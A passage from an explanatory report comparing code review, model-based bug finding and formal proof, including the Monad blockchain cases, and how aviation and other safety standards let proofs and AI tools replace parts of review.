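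Reviewers have particular trouble with delocalised defects, which can be found only by comparing distant pieces of code. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), people with more working memory find more of these defects, and large, complex changes make reviews worse. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) reports that reviewing often demands more than working memory can hold, and that tired reviewers make poorer decisions. In the controlled experiment in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, reviewers found no more defects when changes were split into smaller, self-contained ones. The changes in the experiment were of average size, so splitting might still help with very large ones.

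Proofs have a clear advantage in finding delocalised defects. A verifier checks every call equally thoroughly against the contract of the code it calls, however far apart the two are. But it can only find conflicts that the contracts express.

*The evolution of the code during review* cites earlier studies in which developers and managers expected reviews to catch severe bugs early, but the reviews found a few low-level ones. Those studies covered modern code review, in which a colleague usually reads a change before it is merged into the main code. They are weak evidence about Fagan's inspections, which involve a meeting and much more preparation.

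### Models as reviewers

Language models can now find security bugs with few false alarms. Anthropic's Mythos model flagged 23,019 potential vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. CyberScoop reports that security firms or Anthropic checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed over 90 percent as real, but only about 62 percent as high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found that the model had a lower false positive rate than human testers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*.

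*Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scanner sent 372 bug reports to the maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, who could spot no false positives among them. The reports came with crash logs and steps for reproducing each bug. Such evidence removes most false alarms before a person sees them, but it is available only for faults that show up when the program runs, so a reviewer who suspects that a requirement is wrong has no crash to show.

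Missed bugs are harder to count, because nobody knows how many there are. Another AI tool, OpenAI's Daybreak, had probably missed many of the 372 in radare2, because the maintainer had already fixed everything it found earlier in the year. In the blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a developer called paddo describes asking a second model to review 51 changes that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug in 29. This is one person's log, and the changes may not be typical, but it suggests that one model's approval is weak evidence that a change is sound.

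Google compared a model reviewer with a fuzzer on V8, the JavaScript engine in its Chrome browser. The reviewer, BigSleep, reads new code daily and writes a test case for each bug it finds, while the fuzzer, Fuzzilli, runs continuously. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, counted their reports over six months in three ways:

| What counts | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 441 | 316 |
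| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 45 | 37 |

The tool with the higher count changed twice as the counting got stricter. Groß estimates that the tools' findings overlapped by 25 percent in the bug reports and roughly 60 percent in dedicated experiments. By either estimate, each tool found many bugs that the other would have missed, so Groß recommends using both. A similar count for proof and review could show how much their findings overlap.

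There are few results on whether checklists help models. In the claimcheck experiment, a list of common faults and harmless rewrites helped a model compare contracts with requests, but the model was not reviewing code.

Evidence about people reviewing model-written code is also limited. According to paddo, Claude writes about 90 percent of the code for Anthropic's tool Claude Code, and several layers of tests and model reviews check each change. Between June and September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that developers later reversed fell by over 40 percent. The lower reversal rate is encouraging, but it counts only changes that someone noticed were bad. It also doesn't separate the effect of human review from the effects of tests and model reviews.

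### Four ways of finding logic bugs

Anthropic's December 2026 study of logic bugs is the largest comparison of review with something like proof. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that the benchmark contains 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression libraries zstd and Brotli.

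Claude Mythos 5 received the unpatched source code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run. A run succeeded if any input gave different results in the patched and unpatched versions. The model had to work out which rule the code should obey in blind trials, while the researchers stated the rule in informed trials. They ran every method three times per bug and counted the bug as found if any run succeeded.

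The methods were agentic code review, informal correctness proof (an argument in ordinary language, with no proof checker), fuzzing with the model's help, and symbolic execution directed by the model. Symbolic execution runs code on symbols instead of particular values and uses a solver to find inputs that lead to a bad result.

| Method | Blind: bugs found out of 21 | Informed: bugs found out of 21 |
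|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

Symbolic execution was the only method that used formal reasoning by a machine, and the model found most of its 13 bugs by reading the code. The study therefore shows that an informal argument can be a good way to find bugs, but it doesn't test machine-checked proofs, because no method required one.

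The blind results don't show that review is better than informal proof either. In the case most favourable to review, it found all eight bugs that informal proof found, plus three more. Even then, if the methods were equally good, there would be a one in four chance that the same method found all three extra bugs.

When the rule was stated, code review found 20 bugs instead of 11, and informal proof found 21 instead of 8. These differences are much too large to be chance. The rule works like a checklist question written for that particular bug, but someone writing a real checklist doesn't know in advance which bug the code contains. The results with the rule stated are therefore an optimistic estimate of what a checklist could do.

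The scoring also didn't penalize wrong inputs, so the results don't include a false alarm rate, and it counted a lucky input as much as a correct diagnosis. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on one bug and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 15, but Antipov (2026) cautions in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that newer models remember some of the old bugs.

The models also found 316 bugs outside the benchmark, of which 189 were already known or fixed. In separate work on current software, informal proof exposed more than a hundred violations in the part of the Linux kernel that checks whether eBPF programs are safe to run. One had been there since 2020, according to Antipov. The kernel had a rule that a certain pointer is never zero, and it wrongly applied that rule to a comparison of only 32 bits. Those 32 bits can all be zero even when the full 64-bit address is not, so the kernel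 could approve a program that read memory unsafely. Such results show that informal proof is useful on real code, though code review might have found some of the same violations.

### Category Labs and the Monad blockchain

Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, reports cases that seem to favour formal methods. Monad settles the order of transactions before running them, so it accepts each transaction based on the sender's balance three blocks (batches of transactions) earlier. The sender may have spent the money since, so the design reserves 10 coins in each account for fees. The central theorem is that the sender of every accepted transaction can pay its fee. If a sender couldn't, the whole chain could halt.

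The first version of the design checked only the sender's reserve. Suppose Bob's transaction runs a contract on Alice's account that transfers all her coins to someone else. Bob still has enough money, so the transaction passes. But Monad may already have accepted Alice's next transaction, and she can no longer pay its fee. The team found this mistake in 2025 while modelling the design in Rocq. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same design document and missed the mistake, but found a different bug that people had also found by reading.

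Category Labs describes four bugs in detail:

| Bug | Where it was | Ordinary review by a model | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sender's reserve is checked | Design document | Opus 4.8 missed it | People modelling the design in Rocq |
| A change to the reserve takes effect at the wrong time | Design document | GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 found it; Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it | Formal work, including a Rocq proof attempt by Opus 4.6 |
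| A check relies on an outdated balance | C++ code | Opus 4.8 missed it in repeated trials | A crash on a test network; later, a search for counterexamples to a Rocq specification |
| Code reads past the end of an array | C++ code | Opus 4.8 missed it | A proof that the C++ matched its model |

The outdated balance was a delocalised defect. To run transactions in parallel, Monad uses provisional balances and later confirms that the assumptions behind each result still hold. One team member had relaxed some of these confirmations. The reserve check, which was being written separately, didn't record the assumption it needed. The fault appeared only with certain timings.

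Opus 4.8 could not find this bug when given the code and the design document. When Category Labs gave it the Rocq specification and asked for a proof on paper, it wrote an invalid one. It found the bug only when the next prompt asked for a counterexample. A finished Rocq proof would have ruled the bug out, but the specification was enough to find it without one. Category Labs now writes the specification first, asks for counterexamples, and attempts a proof only if none turn up, because an agent can spend days trying to prove a false statement.

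The array bug did take a proof to find. The code read 64 bytes from the start of a 32-byte array in order to read the next array too. The two arrays are adjacent in memory, but reading past the end of the first is undefined behaviour in C++, so the compiled program may give wrong results. Opus 4.8 missed this even though the prompt asked about undefined behaviour, the kind of general question found on a checklist. The proof caught it because it had to justify every memory access.

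These cases show that formal work can catch bugs a strong model misses in review, but not how often. Formal work originally exposed three of the four bugs, so the sample is biased towards it. In the remaining case, the model had already failed once in the same conversation, so the successful prompt also gave it another try. Category Labs acknowledges that its sample is too small for firm conclusions. Some models also found the second bug without a proof, though they may have been trained on earlier discussions of it.

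### Telling an agent to use formal methods

In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu ran a much larger test of a different question, whether a short instruction to use a technique helps an agent write correct code. GPT-5.6 Sol had to implement the compression format Zstd in Rust under 26 instructions. Some named formal tools such as Lean, Verus or Kani, others named kinds of testing, one asked for an audit first, and one gave no extra advice. Luu ran each instruction 80 times at each of two effort levels and counted how often the program passed every hidden test.

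No technique did dramatically better than the rest, and the prompt with no extra advice did well above average. At the higher effort level, fuzzing and tests of general properties did slightly better on average than formal methods. The agents used most techniques badly. Those told to use formal methods mostly proved irrelevant properties, and the tests were no better. For example, an agent would test a feature that handles four streams of data with four identical streams, so the test couldn't detect code that mixed them up.

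The experiment shows that asking an agent for a proof is not enough if nobody checks what the agent chose to prove. The instructions were written from the perspective of someone with no expertise in the techniques, so the experiment doesn't show what a skilled team could achieve.

### Why the results differ

In both Anthropic's study and the Monad cases, models did much better once they had a precise statement of what the code should do, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Tolmach and Klaus argue that formalisation has this effect too, because it forces people and models to reason explicitly about behaviour and assumptions. A model can also try to infer the rules itself. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), an agent derives properties from Python code and its documentation, then tests them on generated inputs. This gives some of the benefit of a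 specification without a proof, but the agent may infer the wrong rule.

The kinds of bug also differ. Anthropic's scoring required an input that changed the program's output. The Monad array bug might never change the output with a particular compiler, and the outdated balance mattered only with certain timings, so neither would fit the benchmark easily. A fuzzer can compete with a model at finding memory errors that crash a program, as it did on V8, because a crash is a clear signal. Logic bugs usually give no such signal, which helps to explain why fuzzing found almost none of Anthropic's 21.

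Bug-finding contests also don't measure the main benefit of a completed proof, which is ruling bugs out. Even the planted-bug test in the Anthropic and Theorem project compared proof with random testing, not with review. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes an audit that combined bug-finding with proof. Agents built analysis tools that exposed a way to forge signatures and steal funds, and they also produced 95 machine-checked proofs about a large part of the system's core library.

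### The comparison still to be run

None of these studies tests whether a proof can replace part of a checklist review. A direct test would give some teams a full checklist review, and others a proof plus a shorter review without the questions that the proof settles. It would mainly compare how many faults each group left in the program. If the proof and shorter review left no more faults than the full review, teams could safely drop those questions for similar software.

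In a direct comparison of checklist review and proof, the faults should be supplied by people who use neither method, and should include real past mistakes as well as planted ones. Some should be in requirements, timing and unproved code, because a test limited to errors that break a contract would favour proof. Some programs should have no known faults, so that researchers can count how often reviewers raise false alarms and how often the verifier rejects correct programs.

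Whoever writes the specification must not know where the faults are, or the specification would reveal the answer, as the rule did in Anthropic's informed trials. The experiment should also include models that write their own specifications, since they can end up proving irrelevant properties. Both groups need the same total budget, including the time people spend on specifications and the computation used on failed proofs.

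Twenty-one faults would be far too few to distinguish a method that finds 65 percent of faults from one that finds 50 percent. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 170 faults for each method, or fewer if both methods searched for the same faults and tended to find the same ones.

In real software, researchers could also estimate how many faults both methods miss. Category Labs describes a formula that biologists use to estimate the number of frogs in a pond, which multiplies the sizes of two samples and divides by the number of frogs in both. If review found 40 faults, proof found 30 and 20 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two methods together would have found 50, leaving about ten. The formula assumes that the methods find faults independently. If both tend to find the easy ones, the overlap will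 be larger and the estimate of remaining faults will be too low.

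## What safety standards let a proof replace

Nobody has run that experiment yet, but aviation regulators already accept proofs in place of some reviews and tests. Committees wrote the regulators' rules from experience and judgement, so the rules show what a manufacturer can get approved but are only indirect evidence of how many faults each method finds. They are useful here because they divide "review" into separate objectives, each of which a proof may or may not meet.

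### DO-178C and its formal methods supplement

DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA issued in 2011, is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as one acceptable way to comply with US airworthiness rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has an almost identical document. Software gets a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where the effects would be minor. Software at higher levels must meet more objectives.

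A team turns the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then into an architecture and low-level requirements, and finally into code. A low-level requirement describes what one small part of the program must do, so a team can often write it as a contract. People review each stage against the one before, then test the executable against both levels of requirements.

A supplement called DO-333 sets out when formal analysis can replace some of this work. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010), by Brown, Delseny and other members of the group that drafted the supplement, explains the conditions. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and the team must justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send. Someone must also check that each formal requirement matches the original in ordinary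 language.

A team using Dafny would probably find soundness the hardest condition to meet, because the full verifier has no soundness proof. The team would also have to justify every `assume` statement and every precondition on data from outside the program.

A team that proves properties of its source code also needs evidence that the compiler preserved them. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, from the company that sells the main SPARK tools, calls this an open topic and suggests two approaches. The team can study how the compiler translates the code, or run its higher-level tests once with the contracts switched on as run-time checks. The second approach takes little effort, but it covers only the inputs in those tests. A proof about the executable itself, like the ones for RISC-V programs, would make this step unnecessary. Even with such a proof, testing stays mandatory,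 according to Brown and colleagues.

DO-333 also needs a substitute for test coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have executed. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that serves no purpose. A proof covers every path, so coverage can't reveal these problems. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, list the four activities that replace it. The team has to:

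- justify the assumptions behind each proof;
- check that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and input conditions for every output;
- check that outputs depend only on the inputs they should;
- look for code that doesn't correspond to any requirement.

DO-333 assigns the last of these to review or some other non-formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot explain that no practical tool can find all such code, and the standard doesn't accept tools that miss cases. A person therefore still has to read the source of a fully proved program, though they have less to check.

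### Six review objectives for one routine

One of the examples in DO-333 is a routine that checks whether every location in a zone of flash memory holds the value 0xFF, which is 255. AdaCore gives a SPARK version. A simplified version in Dafny is:

```
method TestZone(zone: array<int>) returns (ok: bool)
  ensures ok <==> forall k :: 0 <= k < zone.Length ==> zone[k] == 0xFF
{
  var i := 0;
  while i < zone.Length
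    invariant 0 <= i <= zone.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> zone[k] == 0xFF
  {
    if zone[i] != 0xFF { return false; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
  return true;
}
```

DO-178C has six objectives for reviewing source code like this. The table compares a Dafny proof with a proof that the routine is equivalent to an older version that has already passed review:

| Objective | Dafny proof | Equivalence proof |
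|---|---|---|
| Compliance with low-level requirements | Meets it, for requirements that the contract expresses | Meets part: the old version's compliance carries over, on permitted inputs |
| Compliance with the architecture | Meets part: checks the contract at every call and limits what a method may change | Does not touch it |
| Verifiability | Meets it: a finished proof shows that the code is verifiable | Meets part: shows only that someone can compare the code with the original |
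| Conformity to coding standards | Does not touch it | Does not touch it |
| Traceability to requirements | Meets part: links the code to its contract, but doesn't show that every line is needed | Meets part: links new functions to old ones |
| Accuracy and consistency | Meets part: covers array bounds, division by zero and unset variables, but not stack use, timing or interrupts | Meets part: can rule out new undefined behaviour, but not slower code |

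With the Dafny proof, a reviewer no longer has to work out whether the loop skips the last location. But some coding standards allow only one exit from a function, and Dafny accepts `TestZone` although it has two. Dafny would also accept the method if someone added a second loop that computed a number and never used it. The reviewer still has to look for extra exits and unused computations.

An equivalence proof is weaker for this purpose because it meets none of the objectives by itself. Its value depends on the earlier review, and a rewrite can completely reorganise the code without changing its results.

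AdaCore makes the stronger claim that SPARK's analysis "almost entirely replaces manual reviews and analyses" of source code. SPARK covers more of the architecture objective than Dafny because programmers can specify in its contracts which inputs each output depends on. But AdaCore's list of the objectives SPARK supports omits coding standards and traceability, although AdaCore calls traceability implicit in the text below the list.

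AdaCore's version of the memory test also shows why people still have to review contracts. When the test fails, the routine fills in a record with a failure code and four fields about the state of the memory. The postcondition specifies the code but none of the four fields, so a routine that reported the wrong memory contents would still satisfy it. A quick check that the contract mentions every output would miss this omission, because the contract names the record.

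### Why the model may not need qualification

Before a team can rely on a tool instead of a review, it usually has to qualify the tool, which means collecting evidence that it works. DO-178C has five tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest. Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools, gives the level for each use:

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
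|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the team also uses its results to drop other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A language model that writes flight software belongs in the top row, and it is hard to see how anyone could qualify one at TQL-1. However, FAS, a forum on aeronautical software, explains that a tool needs qualification only when it removes, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. If a checker verifies everything the model writes, the team has to qualify the checker instead. Because a checker can miss an error but can't introduce one, it would need only TQL-5, or TQL-4 if a team working at Level A or B also used the proofs to drop other work.

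This argument works best when the model writes only annotations, because the compiler discards them and nothing the model wrote ends up in the aircraft. If the model also writes the code, the proof verifies only the properties in the contract. The team still has to check coding standards, timing and unnecessary code by other means, as it would for human-written code.

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes this division of labour in a project on cryptographic code. An AI prover called Aleph proved two theorems about a Rust function, and Lean's kernel checked both proofs, so accepting them didn't require trusting Aleph. People still designed the specifications and found the loop invariants. The project wasn't a certification, and two theorems are a small sample.

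Qualifying the checker could be difficult. NASA's *DO-330 Case Studies* notes that formal methods tools had rarely been qualified, so between 2014 and 2016 NASA paid for trial qualifications of several, including the model checkers Java PathFinder and Kind 2. Updates add more work, since EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) calls for an impact analysis whenever a tool qualified under the previous standard changes. Lean's developers fixed several soundness bugs between July and September 2026, and a manufacturer with a qualified copy would have had to assess each fix.

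According to FAS, a tool that helps to develop or verify a TQL-4 checker also needs qualification, unless someone verifies the tool's output. A team that wanted to use con-leche at TQL-4 based on its consistency proof would therefore probably have to qualify Lean's official kernel too, because that kernel checked the proof.

### Cars, industrial systems and railways

DO-178C lists objectives and leaves the choice of method to the team. The main standards for other industries instead list methods and rate how strongly they recommend each one at each level of risk. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, and the railway standard EN 50128 use safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. ISO 26262, for cars, uses ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest.

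| Standard | Formal proof or verification | Inspection or review |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Recommended at SIL 2 and 3, highly recommended at SIL 4 | Formal inspection: recommended at SIL 1 and 2, highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 |
| ISO 26262 (2018), for software units | Recommended at ASIL C and D | Inspection: recommended at ASIL A, highly recommended from B to D |
| EN 50128 (2011) | Recommended at SIL 1 and 2, highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 | Walkthroughs and design reviews: highly recommended at SIL 1 to 4 |

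None of these standards makes formal proof compulsory at any level. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023.

The ratings matter most for a team that wants to drop inspections. Under ISO 26262, a car maker can choose a suitable combination of methods and explain the choice, but should prefer methods with higher ratings. At ASIL D, inspection has a higher rating than formal verification, so a company that relied on proofs alone would have to justify replacing inspection with a lower-rated method. In railways, the two have equal ratings at the highest safety levels, which strongly supports using both but doesn't give a team general permission to replace one with the other.

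ISO 26262 makes it easier to justify using a model to write the proofs. It requires the team to assess whether a fault in a tool could affect safety, and how likely they are to detect the fault. If detection is very likely, the tool needs no qualification. A sound checker would be a good reason to exempt the model from qualification, at least for the proofs it writes.

### Airbus, Dassault and SPARK

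Airbus began moving formal methods from research into its software teams in 2001. Moy and Ledinot describe how "unit proof" replaced some of the unit tests for the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Engineers write the low-level requirements as contracts and data flows during design, then write the module in C. A proof tool checks each function against its contract. The previous standard, DO-178B, didn't fully provide for unit proof, so Airbus had to get the authorities to agree to it as an alternative method.

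Airbus reports that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it makes maintenance easier. Engineers still analyse the compiled code, review the contracts by hand and read the source for unreachable code. High-level requirements remain in ordinary language, so Airbus tests the integrated software against them, including its timing.

Airbus therefore mainly used proofs to replace tests. The experience of Dassault Aviation, which makes Falcon business jets, is more relevant to reviews. Its flight-control software depends on a few hundred assertions, most of which limit the values that variables can take. Control engineers used to check design rules and argue by hand that no input could break an assertion, which took about a person-month for every release. Since 2004, Dassault has experimented with using static analysis tools to prove the assertions instead.

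Setting up the proofs also took about a person-month, so Dassault saved no time on the first release. It saved roughly a person-month on each later release because engineers could rerun the analysis. Formal analysis clearly replaced human analysis here, but the properties were unusually simple, and people still reviewed the list of assertions for completeness. Moy works for AdaCore and Ledinot for Dassault, and one of their three co-authors is from Airbus. Their article doesn't report how many faults the old and new methods missed.

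Industry has used SPARK for many years. Cramer and McIntyre (2025), in *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, list uses in train control, space transport, commercial aviation, air traffic management and the design of graphics processors. This makes SPARK a more realistic choice than Dafny for a team that wants to use model-written annotations in a certified product. But the approvals at Airbus came before language models could write useful proofs, so they are precedents for relying on proof checking, not for using a model to write what is checked.

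### What still needs judgement

The main objection to replacing reviews is that proofs address a problem that aviation had already largely solved. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that, since DO-178B came out in 1992, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements. In their experience, errors in systems already in service tend to be in the requirements. Proving that code meets its requirements therefore can't prevent many deaths.

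Proofs could still save a lot of money, since aviation projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. The safety record also comes from code that people wrote slowly and checked at great expense, so it isn't evidence that reviews would work as well on large amounts of model-written code. Writing requirements formally can also expose gaps in them, as Brown and colleagues point out, but it can't show that the team has thought of every requirement.

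The memory test shows that even a few lines of proved code can check for the wrong value. AdaCore's version treats the memory as 32-bit words and expects each to equal 0xFF. Erased flash memory normally has every bit set, so an erased 32-bit word would equal 0xFFFFFFFF. If the zone is meant to be blank, the proved routine would reject a blank one. Only someone who knows the hardware and the purpose of the test can say which value is right.

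AdaCore's example has a line that would declare the memory volatile, meaning that something outside the program can change it, but the line is disabled. The proof therefore treats the memory as an ordinary array. If another task could write to the zone during the test, the routine might report success just after a location had changed.

The proof doesn't limit how long the test takes either, which would matter if the test had to finish before take-off. Airbus uses formal tools to calculate worst-case running times and stack use for its executables, but that is a separate analysis of the compiled program. Pilots and human-factors specialists need to judge what the crew should see when the test fails and whether the crew would understand it under pressure.

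For Levels A and B, EASA's guidance recommends that designers consider protection that works while the software is running, because static analysis alone may not be enough. EASA also says that formal methods may improve the detection of run-time errors.

### Regulators on AI in 2025 and 2026

EASA (2026) presented a paper to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific in September, which says that AI "tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If people rely on a tool's output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

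This agrees with the older rule for conventional tools and supports pairing an unqualified model with a qualified checker. But the paper is about AI tools in general and doesn't mention code or proofs. The words "fully and independently" also limit how far it applies. A proof checker can fully verify a proof, but not the specification, and a second copy of the model that wrote the specification would be a poor choice of independent reviewer.

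Most of the new rules are about AI that operates inside an aircraft or helps its crew. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leave generative AI, which includes language models, for later. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation.

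The international standards are also unfinished. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists those in preparation in June. A joint European and American aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was due at the end of 2026. The draft ISO 22440, on AI and functional safety, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which could apply to models that write code or proofs. For road vehicles, the slides list ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on AI safety.

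None of these documents records a regulator accepting or rejecting a proof because a language model wrote it. The FAA lists its 2017 circular as active, and DO-178C's objectives apply to code regardless of who or what wrote it. A manufacturer with model-written proofs would therefore have to justify them under rules meant for people and conventional tools, and would probably need to agree on the details with the authority in advance, as Airbus did for unit proof.
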